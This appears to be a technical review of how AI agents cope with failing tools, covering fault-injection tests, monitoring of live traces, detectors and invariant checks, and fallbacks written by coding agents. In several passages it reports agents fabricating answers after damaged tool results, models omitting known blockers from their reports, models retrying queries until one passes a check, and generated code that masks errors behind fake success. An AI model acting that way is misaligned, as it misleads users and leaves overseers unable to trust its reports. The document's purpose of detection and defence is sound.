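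Their test can't measure how often the line makes a model reject good data, because every result in it was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED and declined to answer would have scored perfectly. An evaluator who tries the line should include working tools in the test. The line also depends on the model noticing the failure, which may be why the honesty instruction in RetryRealistic didn't reduce fabrication on partial results, where it went from 38 to 40 percent.

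### Limits of planted faults

All of these faults are synthetic, and nobody has good figures on how often each kind occurs in practice. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, acknowledges that its failures are simulated rather than taken from incidents. It also gives no reward for stopping correctly, so it can't show whether its agents learned to stop.

The bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues used are closer to real incidents, but people mostly report faults that they can see and reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues also left truncated and partial results out of their test, although missing data or fields were the most common problem that Singh and colleagues confirmed in scientific tools. As a result, arguably the most realistic mix of faults lacks the one that caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic.

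An average such as 17.3 percent depends on this mix of faults. Suppose that 90 percent of a shop's faults are timeouts and 10 percent are partial results, and that its agent fabricates at the rates in RetryRealistic. The agent would fabricate after 0.9 × 14.7 + 0.1 × 38.3 = 17 percent of faults. If the proportions were reversed, it would fabricate after 36 percent. The shop can get the share of timeouts from its fallback records, but it has to estimate the share of partial results because those leave no error to record.

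Most of the detailed results come from small or older models. ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL include stronger ones, but none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI runs related tests on its newest models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Broken Search Tool" among the checks for deceptive behavior toward users, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes "Blocker Deception." According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Newer models therefore don't necessarily report failures more honestly.

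Some planted faults also never fire, usually because the agent doesn't make the call that would trigger them. No fault fired in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs in RetryRealistic, 226 of the 1,536 in Kraishan's study, and 55 of the 450 in the Model Context Protocol study. In 26 of those 55, the agent did call tools, but the fault was intermittent and happened not to fire. A fault can also fire without changing anything. In RetryRealistic, the partial-result fault fired in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of those the tool's output had nothing to remove, for example because it was a single row, so only 223 runs received damaged data. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from those 223 runs, the fabrication rate among them was 56 percent, compared with 38.3 percent across all 324.

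Kaynar and colleagues include runs where the fault never fired because the agent didn't call the broken tool, which tends to understate the effect of the faults. Kraishan excludes these runs, which leaves only those where the agent happened to choose the broken tool. An evaluator can log every injection and publish results both with and without the unfired runs. ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, makes unfired runs less common. When several tools could do the same job, it attaches the fault to whichever one the agent calls first.

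## Detecting silent degradation in live traces

A test with planted faults covers only the faults the evaluator thought of. Wu's study of one personal-assistant agent gives the most detailed account of how other faults are found in live use. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single computer and sends its owner digests and analyses through chat apps.

### Eight weeks of incidents in one agent

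Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automated indicator stayed green. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its code and configuration, but a person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or yesterday's analysis never arrived. The tests' poor results partly reflect which failures the study counted, because a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident.

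Two of the incidents involved a fallback. In the first, the component that ran in a fallback mode for five days couldn't find the file that lists the scheduled jobs in any of the three locations it tried, so it switched to a mode without its usual filter. The unit tests passed because their sample files were where the code expected them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that the component was the program that monitored the quality of the other jobs. The program had been scanning three disabled jobs and logging every daily run as a success. The owner traced the problem only after the program's own report mentioned an outdated warning.

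In the second incident, a language model was supposed to write a weekly review. When the model call failed, a simple text filter took over and sent leftover section headings as if they were the review. The job also wrote `"llm": true` to its status file whether or not the model had run. The output looked plausible enough to pass as a review for weeks, and any monitor that relied on the status file would have counted each failure as a success.

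Other incidents lasted longer because the error's cause disappeared on its way to the owner. For two days the evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway." The cause was an exhausted quota, and it dropped out in stages:

1. The main model provider was failing, so the software had switched to a fallback provider.
2. Daytime jobs used up the fallback provider's free quota, and its error response gave this as the reason.
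3. An adapter wrapped that response in a general 502 error, with the reason in the body.
4. The next program read the error's short description and ignored the body.
5. The last program reduced what was left to a code and a phrase.

Each program did something reasonable, but the owner received an alert he couldn't act on. Passing the original error text through every layer would have prevented this, and the fallback record includes an `error_text` field for that purpose.

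Errors can also be mistaken for data. In another job, a function wrote its error messages to the same output stream as its data, so lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" filled a cache meant for news signals. A model then summarized the cache and sent the owner an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The most important fix was a single redirect that sent error messages to a separate stream.

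### Breaking each check on purpose

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to assess how useful the automated checks had been. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had covered that kind of failure. The checks added afterward would at least partly block a repeat of 13. This is a good record against known faults but a very poor one against new ones, and the people who wrote the checks also assessed them.

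A check can report a pass without running. The program that ran Wu's checks read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those 67, the program executed an empty string, which can't fail, and reported a pass every day for months.

Wu found this through a practice called sabotage validation. Unlike fault injection, it tests the monitoring rather than the agent. After adding a check, the operator introduces the fault it is meant to catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and undoes the change. One new check kept passing after Wu had broken the system, and Wu found the other 67 while looking for the reason.

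The follow-up study describes two more defective monitors. One check in the weekly health report stayed green for three months while it tested the last model in the fallback chain as if it were the main one. An alert for a complete loss of the language model searched the logs for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, and its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. Deliberately switching off the model and waiting for the alarm would have exposed either defect the same day.

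Wu also tried to automate the reading of outputs with a program that applies five fixed rules, which look for things like error codes or repeated filler in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model reviews the document and must quote its evidence word for word. The rules flagged all six known bad outputs and none of four good ones, but they missed all four bad outputs of a kind they weren't written for. Sixteen of the 24 incidents then on file had left no trace in the user's text for such a program to detect. The program flagged nothing in 12 days of live use, so its live false-alarm rate is unknown. It also had ten silent failures of its own.

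These figures come from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with Claude, the AI model that had helped build it. No independent person checked the classification. Wu acknowledges that the 70 percent may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study also includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it may miss the ones that stayed hidden longest.

### Detectors trained on labeled traces

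A busy service produces far more output than one person can read, so researchers have tried to pick out suspicious traces automatically. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built one set of 4,275 traces from an assistant that answers questions about stocks and another of 894 from one that researches and writes documents. They varied the question, the system prompt and the underlying model to get a wide range of behavior.

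They reduced each trace to 16 features, including the number of tokens, the time taken, the number of steps and the number of different tools. A script then labeled a trace anomalous if any of three things was true:

- it departed from the path that an annotator had laid out for that question
- it used any agent or tool more than once
- any step recorded an error

The table covers two detectors. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was trained on both normal and anomalous traces. SVDD was trained only on normal traces and flags any trace that falls outside the boundary it fits around them. The false alarm figures were calculated from the published precision.

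| Detector | Assistant | Accuracy | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Stocks | 98.0% | 13 of 438 | 1 of 271 normal traces |
| SVDD | Stocks | 96.5% | 16 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| XGBoost | Writing | 94.8% | 1 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| SVDD | Writing | 89.6% | 2 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

The stated size of the stock set is probably a misprint, because the published class counts add up to 4,725 and the test results fit that total.

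The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the features overlap with the labels. A trace that uses a tool twice is anomalous by definition, and the features count tools and steps. A few lines of code could find repeated tools and recorded errors in a live trace without training. The labeling rule is also too strict for most agents, since it labels a successful retry after a timeout as a failure.

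Most of the anomalies that both detectors missed were short traces that took a wrong path without repeating a step or raising an error. The shop's refund question produced such a trace, with one `web_search`, no error and a quick reply. Pathak and colleagues identify these cases as the main area for improvement.

### What a step count can find

If failing runs tend to be longer, a detector can appear to recognize failure when it mainly measures length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares more complex detectors with simple counts on 660 runs of a customer-service agent, only 64 of which succeeded. None of the signals below requires examples of failed runs.

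Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A language model's judgment | 0.433 |
| Difference between the run's text and the text of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
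| Difference between the model's internal state and its state in successful runs | 0.787 |

For the last signal, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers its network computes, just before each action. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of these numbers over successful runs, then scored each step of a new run by how many standard deviations it was from the mean. The run's score was its highest step score. This method needs access to the model's internals, which a team using a hosted model through an API doesn't have.

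A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would do no better here than counting steps. Such counts are also unreliable. Transcript length scored 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. The internal signal's advantage also shrinks on the hardest cases, the runs in which no tool reported an error. On those runs, the signal scored 0.624 (95 percent interval 0.523 to 0.720).

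Some monitors also try to identify the step at which a run went wrong. On three of the test sets, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, more often than any method tested there. This is because most failed runs stopped too early, and by convention the step where the agent gave up is labeled as the error. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule was about as accurate as guessing. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that doesn't read the run.

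Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 1 percent of runs fail, and a detector flags about 65 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successful runs, only about 6 percent of the flagged runs are failures. A shop with 2,000 conversations a day would have 20 failures. The detector would flag about 13 of them, along with 198 conversations that went well. Nobody would answer 211 alarms a day, but a reviewer with time for 30 conversations could start with the most suspicious ones.

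Language models, a popular alternative, are poor judges of whether a run succeeded on these tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on runs in which the agent might have wrongly reported success. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, because the judges tended to trust a confident closing message. A small detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

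Monitors that look for inconsistent replies can fail too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) evaluated such monitors on long conversations, and none passed its tests for early warning. As the model got worse, its replies became more alike. In 100-turn conversations with GPT-4o mini, consistency fell only slowly, long after the model had lost most of its accuracy.

### Checking that the required calls happened

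Fixed checks on what a run did are often more reliable than a statistical monitor that measures how unusual the run looks. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared the two on the same runs. The fixed checks, which recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, caught 60 percent of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54 percent and raised false alarms on 17 percent of the healthy runs. When the fixed checks also confirmed that the agent had made every required call, they caught 96 percent. On 120 later runs, they caught 93 percent, again with no false alarms.

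These checks suit tasks with a known list of required calls, and recalculating a total won't catch an error caused by truncated rows. But unlike the statistical monitor, they don't need recalibrating for each model. When Dubey fitted that monitor to one small model and applied it to another, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. An agent that falls back to a different model could therefore often set off such a monitor, even if the second model's answers were fine.

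Checking the tool calls can also find failures in runs that ended well. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that her parcel came last week, and the agent calls `issue_refund` without opening the order. If she is right, the refund is correct and any check of the result will pass. But an agent that doesn't open the order could also wrongly refund a later customer who is mistaken or lying about the date.

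Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, look for these runs with the help of ToolGuard, a program that turns a company's written policy into code. Their method works as follows:

1. Find each call in the trace that changes something, such as a refund or a cancellation.
2. Run the policy code for that call, with the same arguments.
3. When the policy code needs to look something up, such as a delivery date, search the earlier part of the trace for that lookup or another that returns the same information.
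4. If there is none, flag the call, because the agent acted without the information that the policy depends on.

Six models each ran 50 airline tasks four times. In 8 to 17 percent of the runs that changed something, depending on the model, the agent reached the right result after skipping a required lookup. GPT5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 of 98 runs. The lookup agents skipped most often was checking that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it.

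The number of false alarms depended heavily on which model wrote the search code in step 3. One author labeled about 400 runs by hand as a reference. Claude Sonnet 4's code found every labeled case with no false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex's code also found every case, but 59 to 65 percent of its flags were wrong because it overlooked lookups that were in the trace. The perfect result rests on roughly 28 cases, and Rabinovich and colleagues used the same cases to choose between the versions. Operators should label some of their own agent's runs before trusting the flags.

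This method can fail when a tool wrapper contains a fallback, because a lookup that returns last night's copy of an order still counts as successful. The checking code has to read the fallback records as well as the tool calls.

### Worse answers from a service that works

An agent can also get worse because its model provider changed something. The requests still succeed, so a harness that switches providers only on an error does not switch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several weeks of this. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. A routine change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some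 people got far more bad answers than average. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and began investigating only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

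Another of the three faults shows how a workaround can hide a bug, which is Huang and colleagues' objection to masking in cloud systems. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the method for finding the most probable tokens.

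Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Seven months later it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three more changes that made answers worse. This time the faults were in the products built around the model API, not in the API itself, so testing the API would not have detected them.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | What the company's tests showed |
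|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, which it accepted for the sake of speed |
| A bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing; the change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Nothing at first; a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop |

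Anthropic called the idle sessions a corner case. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he used such sessions more than new ones. A test that always starts a new conversation would never have triggered the bug.

People outside the model providers have built tools to monitor APIs for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that costs about 14 cents a year per model. Once an hour, it requested a single token from each of 189 model services and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. It flagged a change when the difference from earlier readings was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method can show that a provider has changed something, but not whether the answers are worse, and it works only where the provider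 returns probabilities.

LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that the engineering blog Tech Trenches described in autumn 2026, tests the model's answers directly. Every day it asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions through Claude Code, with a second model as a control. Because it fixes the reasoning effort, it would have missed the March 4 change.

Small daily tests are also noisy. After users reported worse results from Claude Code in January 2026, an engineer on the team confirmed on Hacker News that the harness had a fault from January 26 to 28. In the same discussion, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench criticized a public tracker for running only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

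### A monitoring plan

The shop from the earlier examples could monitor its support agent with a daily set of test questions, alerts on the fallback records, and a weekly reading of real conversations.

The daily test needs questions that the fallbacks can't answer. Each morning a script could create a test order, refund an odd amount such as $37.41, and have a test customer ask how much the refund was. Last night's copy of the orders doesn't contain this amount, and neither does the web or the model's memory. If `get_order` stops working, the agent gets the question wrong, and the fallbacks don't hide any of the drop in the score. The test should use the same default settings as real customers, and some of its conversations should resume after an idle hour.

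Suppose the set has 100 questions and the agent usually gets 85 right. If each question is an independent trial, the daily score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6 points. A score below 74 then clearly indicates a problem, but a 3-point drop like the one in April 2026 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Averaging 13 daily runs cuts the standard deviation to about 1 point, so a 3-point drop would stand out. Running the set five times a day would provide enough runs in three days.

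For the alerts, the shop can count the fallback records separately for each cause. Suppose that 4 of the 60 daily fallbacks in the earlier example are `get_order` timeouts. If timeouts occur independently, their daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of m = 4, and the chance of reaching a threshold T on a normal day is

P(count ≥ T) = 1 − (sum of e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k! for k from 0 to T − 1)

For T = 12 this is 0.0009, or about one false alarm every three years. If the shop sets thresholds at this level for all 11 fallbacks in its inventory, it should expect three or four false alarms a year. For the total, a threshold of about 86 would give the same false-alarm rate.

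Now suppose that a database fault raises the timeouts from 4 to 20 a day:

| Count | Normal day | Alert at | With the fault | Chance of an alert each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fallbacks | 60 | 86 | 76 | About 14% |
| `get_order` timeouts | 4 | 12 | 20 | About 98% |

The alert on timeouts will almost certainly go off on the first day, while the alert on the total could take a week. Smaller faults have to be counted over a longer period. If timeouts rise from 4 to 8 a day, the daily alert has only an 11 percent chance of going off on any given day. A second alert, set at 45 timeouts a week when 28 is normal, has a 94 percent chance of catching the change in its first full week and gives a false alarm about once in ten years.

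Real timeouts come in bursts, so the true false-alarm rate will be higher. The shop should test its thresholds on a couple of months of past records and raise any that would have triggered too many alerts. It also needs an alert for when no timeouts are recorded. With a mean of 4 timeouts a day, about 2 percent of days would have none by chance. Three such days in a row would happen by chance only about six times in a million, so the harness has probably stopped recording timeouts.

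The weekly reading is meant to find failures that no rule covers yet. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call your eval can't* (2026), from a company that sells monitoring software, gives an example. A conference assistant received a question about famous speakers, and its router sent it down a path whose only data tool lists the conference's topics. The answer included Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, among others, and a later response attributed the names to the tool. The trace recorded a successful tool call, so the answer looked well supported until the developer opened the tool's output and found no speakers in it. He then wrote a check that every person named in the agent's answer appears in the data.

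A reader at the shop could review 30 conversations a week, half chosen at random and half from the top of a detector's ranking. Only the random half can show how common a problem is. It helps to read each reply as the customer would before opening the tool outputs. If 2 percent of answers have a fault that the reader would recognize, 15 random conversations have a 26 percent chance of including at least one, and the 60 read over four weeks have a 70 percent chance. Each new kind of failure can then become a fixed check, so the reader can look for other kinds the next week.

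The shop also has to test the monitoring. Once a month, someone could rename `get_order` in a test copy of the agent, run the daily questions, and confirm that the score falls, the fallback count rises and an alert reaches a person. In one of Wu's incidents, the program that carried all messages was down for nine hours. A filter for nighttime messages blocked one alarm on every channel, including the emergency channel. One program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and another restarted the message program and reported success without checking that it worked.

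## Choosing between stopping, warning, asking and carrying on

Tests and monitoring show how often each fallback runs and how often its answers are right, but the builder still has to decide what the agent does when a tool fails. The agent can stop and report the failure, give a substitute answer with a warning, ask a person, or carry on without mentioning the failure.

### The case for fallbacks and the case against

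The main argument for fallbacks is that customers expect a service to stay available, and tools will fail whatever the builder does. AWS's guidance for agents recommends a fallback chain for each critical tool, from the primary tool to a secondary one, then to a reduced mode of operation, and finally to a person. It also recommends automatic cutoffs. For example, the harness might block a tool after five timeouts in a row and try it again 30 seconds later. Without a cutoff, agents keep calling a failing service and add to its load.

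In his AWS essay on avoiding fallback, Jacob Gabrielson objects to the bugs that hide in rarely run code. He also argues that a fallback must be worse than the primary path in some way, or the builder would use it all the time. His example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The retail site's web servers read shipping speeds from a cache and queried a database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up and took down the whole site. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the site would have lost only its shipping speeds.

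Sean Goedecke argues in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* that fallbacks also make it hard to test an idea. He had a coding agent build a program to group wiki pages by topic, a task suited to the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network. Agents given such a task, he writes, usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first one fails. A programmer who tests the program can't tell which method produced the groups, and may reject a good method that never ran.

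The two sides partly agree. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are essential, and advises running them constantly in production. For example, a service can compute both the primary and fallback answers for each request and return one at random, which shows that both paths work. Both AWS documents also recommend monitoring. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* takes a middle position and recommends keeping the fallbacks but writing down what each one may hide. For instance, a retry may hide a brief rate limit, but the harness should alert someone if the retries continue past a set threshold. None of these authors defends a substitute that neither the user nor the operator knows about.

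### How an invariant exposes a wrong result

An agent can stop only if it gets a signal that a result is bad, and many bad results come with a success status. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), the harness checks results against invariants, which are properties that every correct result must have.

One of their test questions asks how many samples in a catalog passed quality control and are tumor samples. Each sample that passed either is a tumor sample or isn't, so the two groups must add up to the total that passed:

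N(passed and tumor) + N(passed and not tumor) = N(passed)

The harness sends the two extra queries itself. Suppose that 240 samples passed and 90 of them are tumor samples, but the API ignores the filter for sample type:

| Query | Correct API | API that ignores the sample type |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and tumor | 90 | 240 |
| Passed and not tumor | 150 | 240 |
| Sum of the two | 240 | 480 |
| Passed | 240 | 240 |

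The faulty answer of 240 doesn't look wrong by itself, but the extra queries show that the API can't have applied the filter, because 480 doesn't equal 240. The harness repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions needs six extra queries.

The check can't catch a fault when the two groups still add up to the total, as they would if the API also counted samples labeled "tumor-adjacent" as tumor samples. It can also raise a false alarm if some samples have no recorded type and so fall into neither group.

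Real services often ignore filters with wrong names. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs, and 10 returned the unfiltered count with no error. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

### Warnings, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then compared ways of using the check. Seven open models answered 36 counting questions while the catalog's API repeated one of six faults on every call.

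| What the harness or prompt did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when nothing was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Allowed "cannot be determined," with no check | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warned the model that the check had failed | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned the model and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
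| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The models detected the warnings. In a test with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, but they still reported the suspect count in 64.4 percent of the warned runs. About 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grading gives no credit for this, though a customer who reads the caveat is better off than one who sees only a number.

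Permission to abstain had no effect without the check, because the model had no reason to doubt the count. With the warning, permission helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. Three larger models, since superseded, varied in the same way. With both the warning and permission, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 2.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1 percent.

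Withholding the count was the only method that worked for all ten models, and it left at most 4 percent of any model's answers wrong. The harness repeats the request once and removes the count from the result if the check fails again. If the model reports an unchecked count anyway, the harness rejects it twice and then answers that the count can't be determined. The RetryRealistic monitor instead leaves the final answer to the agent.

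Removing the suspect count matters as much as rejecting it. In a variant that left it visible, the open models were wrong in 8.8 percent of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9 percent. In about half of their errors, the open models tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question.

Withholding also reduced correct answers, from 16.4 to 2.4 percent of the runs with a fault. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from a single fault, in which the API mishandled only "not" conditions. Under that fault, the original count was right, but the harness's extra query failed. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a model, withholding cut wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 percent and correct ones from 38.9 to 19.0 percent.

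Blocking a bad call doesn't have to end the task. Dip and colleagues also gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Unguarded agents answered correctly in 3.5 percent of runs, and guarded ones in 69.5 percent. Nearly all of this gain came from a simpler check, which rejects any parameter not on the API's published list. The rejection lists the valid parameters, so on most of these APIs the agent could correct its request and try again.

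### Fallbacks that coding agents write

Agents also put fallbacks into the programs they write. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The tools repeatedly hid errors from users. In a journal app, for example, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. The coding agent had used a placeholder API key, so every call failed, and the app displayed the fixed text "Today was a good day…" whatever the user had written.

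The lab tested the tools in November 2025 and gives no failure rates or comparison with human programmers. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compares AI-written and human-written code, using a program that scans for signs of hidden failure. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 in 955 human-written files of similar size and language. The largest difference was in code that catches errors and discards them, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. On the check for scattered fallbacks, the two groups were nearly equal, at 33 and 35. This supports the complaint that AI-written code hides errors, but not the claim that it contains more fallbacks. The files may come from different kinds of software, which could explain part of the gap.

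Goedecke and Parris both suspect that training is the cause, since a program that returns something tends to get more reward than one that crashes, but neither tests this.

A reviewer can learn to recognize the pattern. This function looks up a refund:

```python
def refund_status(order_id):
    try:
        return orders.get(order_id)["refund"]
    except Exception:
        return "processing"
```

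If the database is down, the order doesn't exist or the field name contains a typo, the customer hears that the refund is processing. Deleting the `try` and `except` lines would let the error reach the calling code. Several other signs are worth searching for, most of them covered by Parris's checks:

- a success message after a failed write
- an empty value that can mean either "nothing found" or "the lookup failed"
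- startup code that catches an error and continues
- sample data or placeholder keys outside the tests
- automatic retries of a payment, with no protection against paying twice

The quickest check is to enter an invalid API key and run the program. If the journal app still produces a summary, the summary isn't coming from the model. Asking another model to review the code is less reliable. When Parris tried this, the model passed two files on every check, although the scanner had found seven kinds of problem in one and eight in the other. But some of the scanner's findings could be false alarms.

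Model developers now address the habit in their recommended prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the instruction "do not add broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks." Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a narrower instruction, which rules out fallbacks for situations that can't happen but still allows validation of user input and external APIs. The journal app's fallback handled a failed external call, so OpenAI's instruction clearly covers it, but Anthropic's may not.

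Neither guide reports how well its instruction works, but studies of other rules suggest a partial effect. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code," were the most helpful kind of rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites another in which coding agents complied with 67.0 percent of rules given only in the prompt and 88.3 percent when separate code also checked them. It also cites an exploratory result from 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions. A team can therefore put the rule in the prompt and have an automated check reject any new code that catches every exception. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) warns that without such tooling, a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

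Passing tests are weak evidence that the error handling works. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which lines of agent-written code the tests run. The tests missed 81.0 percent of the lines in Python error-handling blocks and 86.0 percent of those in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In Python, the tests also missed 63.1 percent of ordinary assignments, so a large part of the problem there is thin testing in general.

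Tests can also bypass the real service by using mocks, stand-ins that return prepared responses. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36 percent of coding agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26 percent of other test commits. Mocks are useful for simulating an outage, but any test that mocks the summary service would pass even with the journal app's placeholder key. Reviewers should ask for one test that calls the real service and another that makes the call fail and checks that the user sees an error.

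*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) gives an example of replacing a fallback with an error. A Minecraft agent's code for collecting flint used a standard mining function if it was available and a cruder digging command otherwise. The digging command bypassed the system's usual error handling. The system revised the code to remove the digging command and raise an error whenever the mining function was missing.

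### A rule for choosing

Whether to stop or carry on depends on how often the fallback is right and how much a wrong answer costs. Let d be the share of fallback answers that are right, s the cost of stopping, and w the cost of a wrong answer that nobody detects. A right answer costs nothing. Carrying on silently then costs (1 − d)w on average, so it beats stopping only if

(1 − d)w < s, or d > 1 − s/w

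Suppose that stopping has a loss of 1, because the customer has to wait for a person, and a wrong answer has a loss of 5. Carrying on is then better only if the fallback is right more than 80 percent of the time. At d = 0.6, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the agent should stop. At d = 0.9, it is 0.5, so the agent should carry on.

The d in this formula is the rescue rate. It holds only for a similar mix of cases, as with the default approvals in Trace2Policy. A small sample also leaves d uncertain. If a fallback was right in 27 of 30 cases, the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 97 percent, so d could be above or below the 80 percent threshold.

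A visible label changes the calculation because some users will check a labeled answer. Suppose the label costs 0.1 in extra reading and lost confidence, and an error that the user catches costs 1, the same as stopping. If users catch a share c of the errors, the average cost is

0.1 + (1 − d)(c × 1 + (1 − c) × 5)

| Share of fallback answers that are right | Carry on silently | Label, half of errors caught | Label, 80% of errors caught | Stop |
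|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1 |

A label can make a mediocre fallback worth using, but it has only drawbacks if everyone ignores it. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the warning alone prevented only about 5 percent of the wrong answers, which is a reason not to assume a high value of c. Those warnings went to models, and customers may respond differently, so a shop would have to measure the effect on its own users.

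The same comparison applies to asking a person. If asking the customer for the missing order number has a penalty of 0.3 and almost always gets the number, the penalty is lower than for stopping. Asking is also better than guessing unless the guess is right more than 94 percent of the time.

Irreversible actions need a much higher threshold because nobody can correct the error afterward. If the penalty for a wrong action is 50, the fallback has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. Anthropic's guide suggests telling the model to ask before any action that is hard to reverse. Its sample prompt guides the model but can't enforce this, so the guide also advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

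The same penalties help compare withholding a suspect result with repairing it. Dip and colleagues also tested a harness with a fallback, which recounted by another method whenever the check failed. The table scores their results with a penalty of 1 for each unanswered question and 5 for each wrong answer.

| Cost per 100 tasks with a fault | Faults the repair was designed for | New kinds of fault |
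|---|---|---|
| No check | 380 | 306 |
| Repair the count | 55 | 252 |
| Withhold the count | 104 | 179 |

Repair is the better choice for known faults but the worse one for new faults, where it produced 49 wrong answers that were marked as verified. A builder can therefore use a repair only for faults on which it has passed tests, and withhold the result otherwise.

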